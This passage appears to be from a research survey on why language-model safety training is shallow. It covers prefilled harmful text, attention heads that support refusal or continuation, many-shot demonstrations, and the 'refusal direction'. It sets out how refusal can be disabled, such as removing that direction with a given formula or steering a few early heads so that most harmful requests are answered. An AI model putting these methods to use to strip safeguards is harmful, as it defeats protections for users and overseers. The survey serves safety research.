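Qi and colleagues attribute shallow safety training to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then break off. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that the developer could penalise. On this view, shallow safety training is another case of thin coverage, but the data lack examples for a position in the answer rather than for a type of task.

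Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that supervised training on refusals concentrates the training signal on the words that start the refusal. Each training step raises the score of the correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, the increase is proportional to 0.95. If it gives a later word 99%, because the sentence is obviously a refusal by then, the increase is proportional to only 0.01.

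Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property *autoregressive consistency*: once a text has taken a direction, the model becomes confident about how it continues. They prove that if the pretrained model gives nearly all the probability to the actual next token beyond some position, and training takes small enough steps, predictions beyond that position stay close to the pretrained model's. The result covers supervised training and direct preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation trains on harmful answers as well as refusals, so a lack of harmful examples alone would not explain why it has little effect late in a harmful answer.

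Real models satisfy the theorem's main assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, for both harmful answers and refusals. A training signal of 0.5 is not negligible, particularly when a refusal runs to hundreds of tokens. Lyu and colleagues reply that a probability of 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well. That seems right, and it suggests that much of the training signal from later tokens teaches the model a preferred phrasing. Still, the theorem describes a tendency more than it proves that safety training must be shallow.

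*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration of training on early tokens to autoregressive training, whichever alignment method the developer uses. The experiments on deeper training are evidence against this claim if it means that the concentration is unavoidable.

### Can training reach further into the answer?

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with both a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request. Otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model had to learn to stop answering and refuse.

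| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Harmful answers before the training | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The rate under varied sampling settings also fell, from 54.9% to 11.3%. The quality of the model's ordinary answers hardly changed, with a judge preferring them to an older OpenAI model's answers 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. The model still predicted one token at a time after this training, so token-by-token prediction alone can't force a model to finish a harmful answer it has started.

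But these tests stayed within the range of the training examples. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma-2-9B model with this kind of training on answers that already contained 500 harmful tokens. It refused to continue in 47 to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version almost never did. So some of the protection extended well beyond the training range, though far from all of it. The study counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so it may have missed refusals worded differently.

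Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models in 2025. On the AdvBench benchmark, OpenAI's open gpt-oss model refused less than 10% of the time after 25 harmful tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100. A simple probe could detect the harm in the internal activity of the open models they tested, even when those models continued instead of refusing.

Recovery from harmful text also depends on more than its distance from the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with Qi and colleagues' method, then tested it with 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text at different places in the answer. When the text came at the start, 4 to 21% of answers were harmful, compared with 18 to 34% when it came later. Training that covered harmful text at positions throughout the answer reduced the second range to 3 to 6%. With the original method,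 the model had apparently learned to recover from the situations in its training data, and only partly learned a general rule about harmful text.

More recent training methods also change predictions beyond the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the data for direct preference optimisation in stages roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens in three models. Between positions 20 and 100, the paper's average measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

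Two other methods make the model write something before it replies. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and reports a high KL divergence from the model before this training throughout responses to safety-related inputs, with little change on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the conversation and commits to a decision before it answers. The divergence due to training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The model therefore decides after it has written something about the request, but the reply still depends heavily on a short stretch of text. KL divergence also shows only that predictions have changed, so behavioural tests are needed to establish whether the change protects refusal.

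### Attention heads on both sides

If refusing and continuing compete to determine a model's answer, different parts of the network might support each outcome. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared two versions of the same harmful requests, one that the models usually refused and one that they answered more often.

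They first used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that follows the influence of one component through the network. They swapped the activity of a single attention head between the two versions and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Most heads made little difference. In the Llama model, the influential ones were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 of its 32 layers. (The paper describes copying activity from the complying run into the refusing one, but its formula makes sense only for the opposite direction, so it is unclear which swap produced these results.)

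Deng and colleagues then switched off each of the ten most influential heads in turn. They labelled a head a *safety head* if switching it off made harmful answers more common, and a *continuation head* if it made them rarer. To test the labels, they removed heads in groups or multiplied their output by five. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat when they changed three heads at once, using the version of the requests that weakens refusal.

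| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Random heads removed | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |

Amplifying the two groups had large and opposite effects on all three benchmarks, while removing random heads did almost nothing. This is causal evidence that a few heads can change whether the model complies or refuses. But removing heads is more informative about what normally happens, because a fivefold increase may never occur with real inputs. Without the three continuation heads, the model still gave at least 70% as many harmful answers as before on every benchmark. Other components must therefore have produced most of the compliance or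 compensated for the missing heads.

The validation is also partly circular. Deng and colleagues labelled heads by their effect on the rate of harmful answers, then checked the labels by measuring the same rate on the same benchmarks, so the results for removing safety heads more or less repeat the definition of a safety head. The amplification results are less circular because the labels came from removing heads, and a head whose removal lowers the rate doesn't necessarily raise it when amplified.

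A separate experiment included a control for amplification. At each step, Deng and colleagues ran the model normally, then with the safety heads amplified, then with the continuation heads amplified, and combined the scores:

z = z_base + α × (z_safety − z_continuation)

With α = 3, harmful answers from the Llama model fell from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. With randomly chosen heads, they fell only to 24% and 53%. Qwen showed a similar pattern, although its score on an instruction-following test dropped from 72.5 to 61.6. Deng and colleagues apparently chose α by comparing results on these same two benchmarks, so these results may somewhat overstate the reductions.

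The labels also group heads that may do different jobs. When asked only whether a request was harmful, the Llama model recognised 89% of harmful requests normally and 51.5% without its safety heads. Qwen recognised 97.1% without its safety heads. Deng and colleagues conclude that the heads help to recognise harm in Llama and to carry out the refusal in Qwen. The name "continuation head" is more speculative, because they did not test whether these heads help the model continue ordinary text. The heads might instead help the model follow instructions or agree with the user, which would produce the same results.

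Both models are small and old, dating from 2023 and 2024. The experiments also used greedy decoding, so they could miss changes in probability that left the most likely token the same. Because they stopped after 32 tokens, perhaps two dozen words, they could also miss any later refusal.

### A refusal delayed by grammar

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a refusal of that kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One input led the model to start a harmful answer before its internal activity clearly represented the request. The model completed one sentence and then refused to continue.

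Their method replaces part of the network with a more readable approximation built from about 30 million *features*, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a type of dangerous request. They traced how features influenced one another and the next token, then tested some of these links by switching features on or off in the real model.

Partway through the model's first sentence, features for the dangerous topic were roughly 80% as active as during an ordinary refusal, but the model had only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse. A little later, about 30% of sampled continuations still avoided specifics. Once the model had produced its first specific detail, it was very likely to finish the sentence or clause. At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests and features that respond to sentence boundaries together promoted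 the word that opened the refusal.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes the delay partly to a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms. Normal text rarely breaks off mid-sentence, so a model that predicts text well gives such a break a low probability. The model can change direction at the start of a new sentence without making a grammatical error.

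The interventions support a role for sentence boundaries but leave the mechanism unclear. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the sentence-boundary features and held the attention patterns fixed, the model still refused, but with a different opening word. It kept complying when they also let the attention patterns change. The important step therefore seems to involve where the attention heads draw information from, but the method does not explain how the attention patterns arise.

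This is also a single case. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are a biased sample. With slightly different versions of the prompt, the model refused with high probability in the middle of the sentence. So pressure for coherence can delay a refusal, but a small change to the prompt can be enough to overcome that pressure.

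### What next-token prediction explains

Next-token prediction helps explain why an answer tends to continue as it began, and why safety training that changes only the first few words leaves a model vulnerable. It doesn't explain why the answer would begin by complying. The pretrained models that Qi and colleagues tested continued a refusal about as readily as anything else, so the tendency to continue also protects refusal when the answer starts as one. Whether the model starts by complying or refusing depends on the scores it gives the first few tokens, which depend on the pretraining data, the post-training and the context.

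Next-token prediction is also only part of how chat models are trained. Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers, including ones that would be unlikely in ordinary text. The model still generates one token at a time, but developers have considerable control over which tokens become likely, as the experiments on deeper training show.

Shallow safety training could explain part of the effect of demonstrations. If post-training mainly protects the first few tokens of an answer, demonstrations would only need to change the scores for those tokens, and the rest of the harmful answer would follow. This is an inference, because the experiments on shallow training put harmful text in the model's own answer, not in earlier examples. Shallow training also doesn't explain how a compliant answer to one request raises the score of a compliant opening for another.

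Continuing a pattern is also not clearly different from inferring a task, since a model that infers the task from earlier answers will usually continue their pattern too. The two explanations can be distinguished only if a model follows the most recent text when the context as a whole points the other way. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have done this when it continued its unfinished sentence while features for the dangerous topic were strongly active. The single refusal that Chen and colleagues placed after the request may be another example, although there the most recent text favoured refusal.

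## Which parts of the network carry a task from the examples to the answer?

Whether a model infers a task or continues a pattern, information from the demonstrations has to reach the position where the answer begins, and only attention heads can move it there. Researchers have found two kinds of head that do this for harmless tasks. *Induction heads* copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text, and *function-vector heads* carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task. If the same heads carry compliance from harmful demonstrations to the next answer, a developer might protect refusal by changing them. There is little direct evidence that these heads carry compliance, because most experiments used simple word tasks and models without post-training.

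### Induction heads

An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, which gives each of them a score. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a final linear step, the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

output = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

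Here each p is a weight and each v is a value. A head *attends* to the positions that get large weights.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the residual stream at "sat" records that the previous token was "cat". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final "cat" matches positions whose previous token was "cat". The induction head therefore attends to "sat" and raises the score of "sat" as the next token. Once the model has produced "sat", the same two steps raise the score of "on", and the process repeats through the rest of the sentence.

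The second head uses the first head's output, so the circuit needs at least two layers. The circuit works for any repeated tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score.

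Induction heads could weaken refusal fairly directly. In a series of compliance demonstrations, every answer follows the same marker for the start of the assistant's turn. After the final request, an induction head could attend to the words that followed the earlier markers and raise their scores. If those words opened compliant answers, the model would be more likely to begin by complying. This would matter most in models whose safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. No experiment has confirmed that induction heads have this effect.

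Given other pairs of English and French words, a model can complete "goodbye" with "au revoir". Exact copying can't explain this, because "au revoir" appears nowhere in the input. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads perform a looser form of copying, matching text that is similar in meaning instead of identical, and that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

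Olsson and colleagues base this on 34 transformers that they followed through training. Early in training, every model with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads, and its in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Removing induction heads from small models also greatly reduced in-context learning. But they rate the evidence for their main claim as strong and causal only for small models without MLP layers, and as medium and correlational for large models.

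*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this development mathematically. In a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, the time before an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length.

### Function vectors and task vectors

A second line of research starts from the task rather than from copying. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads whose output would make a model perform a task even without useful demonstrations.

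For antonyms, for example, they first ran the model on prompts with correct pairs of opposites and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers, so that the pairs no longer showed a consistent task. Finally, they ran the shuffled prompts again, each time replacing one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. A head's effect was the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

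effect = p(right answer | shuffled, head replaced) − p(right answer | shuffled)

They averaged each head's effect over many tasks and picked the heads with the largest averages. In GPT-J, this gave 10 of the 448 heads. A task's *function vector* is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors by adding them to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. The table shows accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into French.

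| Model | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The tests included only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper demonstrations, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaced the demonstrations. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the vector and no demonstrations was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

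The vectors also worked in text unlike the original prompts. In ordinary sentences about a word's meaning, GPT-J gave the word's opposite less than 3% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to between 46% and 68%, depending on the sentence. Adding the vectors in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that a function vector triggers later computation rather than containing the answer.

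Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result by another method. They gave the model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy question, "Plum →". They copied the whole residual stream at the last arrow, at an intermediate layer, and patched it into a run that contained only the real question, "Corn →". The first prompt did not mention corn, so to answer "Yellow" correctly, the model had to combine the task from this copied *task vector* with the word in the second prompt.

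Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. With neither the demonstrations nor the vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

Hendel and colleagues also found that when the vector and the demonstrations conflicted, the model usually performed the vector's task. In one test, the demonstrations showed how to pick the last item of a list, and the model did this correctly 95% of the time. When they patched in a vector for picking the first item, the model picked the first item 78% of the time, although the demonstrations were still in its context. In two similar tests, the model performed the vector's task 77% and 95% of the time.

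If demonstrations of compliance produce a comparable vector, a researcher could in principle isolate it. But Hendel and colleagues used only simple tasks with one-token answers. A harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long, and complying with a request is a much less specific task than naming a colour. Todd and colleagues' vectors also came from short prompts, whereas it took dozens of demonstrations to weaken Claude 2.0's refusals.

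### Which heads matter more?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 pretrained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention to repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on Todd and colleagues' method. The top 2% of heads on each score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related, because in most models the top heads on one score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

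Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1 to 20% of the attention heads with each head's average output over many tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks after ten demonstrations. Removing function-vector heads this way lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size.

When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, accuracy also fell somewhat, but mostly because some of those heads had high function-vector scores too. When they kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters had about as little effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

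The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes mainly from their different measure of in-context learning, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

The choice of measure could also matter for refusal, because the likelihood of a particular harmful answer depends on its wording as well as on whether the model complies. Induction heads might contribute more to the wording, and function-vector heads more to whether the model complies. If so, removing induction heads could lower that likelihood without changing how often the model refuses.

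Yin and Steinhardt's comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because they chose those heads for their effect on tasks with demonstrations but chose induction heads only for their attention patterns. They reduced this bias by using one set of tasks to choose the heads and another to test them. Llama 2, the only Llama model in the study, had unusually low function-vector scores, so the importance of these heads may vary with architecture.

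They also traced how the heads develop, using eight checkpoints from the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads.

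Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the network learn a better one. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, but removing heads with little sign of induction still had a large effect. Preventing induction heads from forming during training could test the first idea more directly.

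### How demonstrations combine

A function vector describes the state after the last demonstration, but refusal declines gradually, so it matters how earlier demonstrations contribute. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it. This follows fairly naturally from attention, since a head's output is a weighted average of the values it attends to.

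*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) splits function vectors into the contributions of individual demonstrations and finds that some contribute more than others. Unambiguous demonstrations receive more attention than ambiguous ones. "Sheep → sheep" could show either how to form a plural or how to copy a word, while "cat → cats" almost certainly shows a plural. Swapping only the keys between the two kinds of demonstration showed that the keys caused the difference in attention. When the experiment disrupted this structure, attention returned to a general preference for certain positions and for recent text.

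If the same applies to refusal, an answered harmful request should influence the model more than an answered harmless one, because an ordinary assistant would also have answered the harmless request. The preference for recent text might help explain why a single refusal placed after the final request had such a large effect in Chen and colleagues' tests. Neither idea has direct support, since the experiments that suggest them involved no refusals.

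*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes information that identifies a task from a representation that can transfer the task to another run of the model. The task's identity was readable throughout the context, but the transferable representation appeared only at certain tokens and changed unevenly as the context grew. A probe could therefore detect a demonstrated task at positions where patching would have no effect, and an experiment on refusal that patched at those positions could miss a real effect.

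*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) zeroed the outputs of attention heads that were sensitive to the answers in the demonstrations. In three Pythia models and two families of rules, some of these heads supported the demonstrated rule while others suppressed it. Removing both kinds together shows only their net effect, so if refusal changes little, two large effects could have cancelled out.

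### A possible source of the power law

In an appendix to the first version of its many-shot study, Anthropic uses a simplified model of attention to suggest why compliance might follow a power law. A single head gathers information from n demonstrations, gives each the same weight and passes the result to the final question. The head also gives some attention to a marker at the start of the text. Its output is:

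output = [c / (n + c)] × v₀ + [n / (n + c)] × v̄

Here v₀ is the value at the start marker and v̄ is the average value of the demonstrations. The constant c is the marker's weight divided by the weight of one demonstration. As n grows, the output approaches a limit that depends only on the demonstrations.

The first route to a power law applies when all the demonstrations are identical, as in a long run of one repeated token. The average v̄ then stays the same, and only the marker's share of the attention changes. With an arbitrary c of 100, that share is 99% after one demonstration, 91% after 10, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. Once n is much larger than c, the share falls in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1.

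In the second case, the demonstrations differ, and each value consists of the shared task plus something specific to that demonstration. Averaging gradually cancels the specific parts. For a single set of n demonstrations, what remains typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n (an exponent of 1/2), so it halves when the number of demonstrations quadruples. When the results are averaged over many sets, errors in opposite directions largely cancel, and a revised version of the derivation gives an exponent of 1 in this case too.

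The remaining layers turn the head's output into a probability of a harmful answer. Near the limit, small changes in the output change the probability roughly in proportion, so the probability follows the same power law. The negative log-likelihood does too, if the limiting probability is above zero.

Anthropic left tests of both mechanisms to future work, but the model fits some of the behavioural results. Safety training that affected only the later layers could change the height of the curve but not its exponent, which is roughly what Anthropic found. If those layers stopped responding to the head's output after a harmful request, the curve would become flat, as it nearly did in most of Ackerman and Panickssery's tests.

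Other results fit the model less well. The exponent comes only from the averaging, so the model doesn't explain why larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents. It also treats all positions alike, although the position of a refusal example matters a great deal. Because the derivation assumes that the output is already close to its limit, it explains little about the early part of the curve, where refusal starts to weaken.

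The model also differs from the Bayesian tally because it uses a weighted average, which is bounded, rather than a sum of evidence that can grow without limit. Compliance could therefore level off well below 100%, however many demonstrations the context contains. The shape of the curve may not be enough to tell which account is right, because the demonstrations' share of attention, n / (n + c), is a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of n. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, logistic curves fitted chat models about as well as the Bayesian formula did.

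### Do these heads weaken refusal?

These results suggest a *shared-circuit hypothesis*, in which the heads that carry harmless tasks from the demonstrations to the answer also carry compliance with harmful requests. This is plausible because learning from harmful examples does not obviously require a separate mechanism. But showing that a head carries the antonym task does not show that it affects refusal. A chat model could represent compliance as the demonstrated task and still refuse if post-training had changed how later layers use that representation.

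No published study seems to have removed or patched induction heads or function-vector heads while measuring refusal. Bigelow and colleagues come fairly close in theory. They assume that demonstrations and steering move the same internal state towards a target concept, but they test this mainly through behaviour and do not trace which heads carry the task.

Other studies have removed heads and measured compliance without first establishing that those heads carry tasks. Deng and colleagues did this with their safety and continuation heads. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) removed heads one at a time in reasoning models to find those that suppress refusal. Removing the heads that met its 3% threshold brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. Removing many more risked making the model unable to generate normal text.

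*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studied harmful requests wrapped in other text. Removing selected attention heads made the model comply less often and mostly preserved its behaviour on ordinary instructions. Harmful wrappers drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether or not the model complied. The amount of attention on the surrounding text therefore doesn't explain compliance by itself, and the information the heads carry from that text may matter more.

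These studies show that a limited number of heads can have a large causal effect on compliance, but not whether those heads learn from demonstrations, follow instructions or support refusal in some other way. The studies of induction heads and function vectors identify what the heads do on harmless tasks, but mostly use pretrained models that would rarely refuse anything. Connecting the two sets of findings would require a chat model that both refuses reliably and learns from demonstrations.

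### What a shared circuit would mean for defences

If the hypothesis is true, switching off the shared heads to protect refusal would also impair the model's ability to learn harmless tasks from examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that models without function-vector heads became much worse at ordinary tasks presented with demonstrations. A chat model changed in this way might refuse more reliably but no longer pick up a user's labelling scheme or preferred format from a few examples. Testing it on ordinary instructions might not reveal this damage, because following an instruction may not depend on the same heads as learning from examples.

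*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports that halving or increasing the output of important attention heads had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance, even when removing those heads completely had a clear effect.

A more selective defence would leave the heads alone and change only the information about compliance. This may be possible because different tasks produce different vectors. Hendel and colleagues made 50 task vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and dummy questions, and each task's vectors formed their own cluster. If compliance with harmful requests had an equally distinct vector, a developer could try to remove it without affecting translation or classification. However, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* notes that a single pattern of internal activity can combine directions used for several kinds of task, so removing one may damage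 others.

Training could achieve the same result without anyone locating the vector. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning may have done this by changing what shared heads write after harmful examples, or how later layers use the vector. Their tests measured only behaviour, so the results can't show which of these happened or whether the circuit was shared.

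## Does the model stop recognising harm, or stop acting on it?

Even if attention heads carry compliance from the demonstrations to the answer, a chat model could still refuse if it recognised the new request as harmful and acted on this. Refusal could fail because the model gives too little attention to the request, because it attends to the request but does not represent it as harmful, or because it represents the request as harmful and answers anyway.

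The difference matters to developers because a monitor could detect the harm in a request that the model wrongly answers only if the model's internal activity still represents that harm. In that case, developers could also try to reconnect the representation to refusal through further training. The two failures can also occur together, since a model that barely attends to a request may fail to represent it properly.

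Most of the relevant experiments used no demonstrations, so it takes an inference to apply them to in-context learning.

### The refusal direction

To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions. They ran each model on 128 instructions of each kind and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. At every layer and each of these positions, they averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

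r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

This *difference of means* gives one candidate vector for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusal when removed and caused it when added, with little other effect on the model.

To add the direction, they added r to the residual stream at one layer. To remove it, they subtracted the part of every vector that pointed along it, at all layers and positions:

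x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, and r̂ · x measures how far x points along it. Suppose there are only two dimensions, harmful instructions average (3, 1), and harmless ones average (1, 1), so r is (2, 0). Removing the direction turns the vector (2.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). Adding r to the harmless vector (1.2, 0.9) gives (3.2, 0.9), close to the harmful average. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and removing one direction leaves the others unchanged.

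The 13 models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each family, removing the direction made the models refuse less and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their instructions contained no demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether demonstrations act on this direction.

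"Necessary" also seems too strong for the Llama 2 models. With the direction removed, the 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 63% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but to only 4% with its default one. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 78 or 79% with or without its system prompt. Llama 2's default system prompt contains safety guidelines, although further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that its wording doesn't fully explain the gap. At least some models can apparently still refuse without the direction if the context supports refusal.

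### Is it a direction for harm or for refusal?

The difference of means can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones. The direction could represent either or a mixture of both. In one published example, when Arditi and colleagues added the direction, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and explained that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may only have made the model start refusing, after which a warning about danger was the natural way to continue.

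Zhao and colleagues (2025) clustered models' internal states to look for separate encodings of harm and refusal. According to *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), these results suggest that models recognise harm and carry out refusal at different token positions. If so, a context could disrupt one and leave the other intact. But clustering gives only correlational evidence.

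*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* used activation patching to get causal evidence. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart that differed in one key word. Patching copied activity at one position, over three neighbouring layers, from the harmful run into the harmless one, to test whether the model would then refuse. Over 40 pairs, patching at the harmful word had an effect from the earliest layers, as expected. The effect was strongest at the tokens just after that word, in the middle layers, and weaker at the end of the input.

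Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the end of the input, so it may reflect the result of a decision the model had largely made earlier. The patching experiment also used no demonstrations.

Another way to separate harm from refusal is to study refusals that have nothing to do with harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared safety refusals with cases in which a model declines because it can't know the answer. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In a typical set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist and another for the private number of a real person, each paired with a similarly worded control that the model should answer. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

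For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues calculated a direction by subtracting the model's activations on the control prompts from its activations on the refused prompts. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layer where the directions agreed most, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. The study also reports that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the average of the two. This figure follows geometrically from the cosine similarity, so it isn't separate evidence.

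A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

A large part of the refusal direction therefore seems to represent declining requests in general. A context could weaken that part without affecting whether the model recognises harm, so a weaker refusal direction would not by itself show that recognition had failed.

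Son and colleagues describe the model as first committing to refuse, with later layers specifying the reason. This order is less certain than the overlap, because the gap between the two probes was already present in early layers. Their prompts also contained no demonstrations, and they kept only those on which all six models behaved as intended, so the study shows how successful refusal works but doesn't show what changes when refusal fails.

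### What remains when refusal fails

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, started with about 10,000 altered versions of harmful requests and kept those that a model answered after refusing the original. This left 378 pairs of original and altered requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some of the altered versions contained many demonstrations, but the main results pool these with other kinds of alteration.

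For each attention head, Yin and colleagues measured how far its output at the end of the input pointed towards refusal. Of the 416 heads they analysed in Llama 3, 21 pointed less towards refusal in the altered versions, and most of these were in the first four layers. Another 17, mainly in the middle layers, pointed more towards refusal. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern. Yin and colleagues conclude that the altered text suppresses a few early heads while the model's representation of harm survives.

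Yin and colleagues tested the early heads by pushing the output of eight of them away from refusal while the model read ordinary harmful requests. Llama 3 then answered 95% of the requests and Llama 2 answered 82%. When they did the same to about 20 random heads, the models answered only 4% and 10%. Changing the output of these few early heads is enough to stop most refusals, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that real contexts weaken refusal only in this way.

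Their evidence that harm remains represented is weaker. They measured "harmful features" along the refusal direction, so the activity that survived could be a remnant of the refusal signal rather than recognition of harm. For harmful requests, average activity in the middle layers of the altered versions also fell, to 56% of its normal level in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. This average ignores signs, so it counts activity pointing away from refusal as much as activity pointing towards it.

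A detector built from the models' internal activity gives better evidence, because it identified harmful inputs more accurately than the models' own refusals did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its average score over ten benchmarks was 0.86 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose refusals scored 0.51. For Llama 3, the detector scored 0.89 and the refusals 0.80. These models apparently had information about harm that they often failed to act on.

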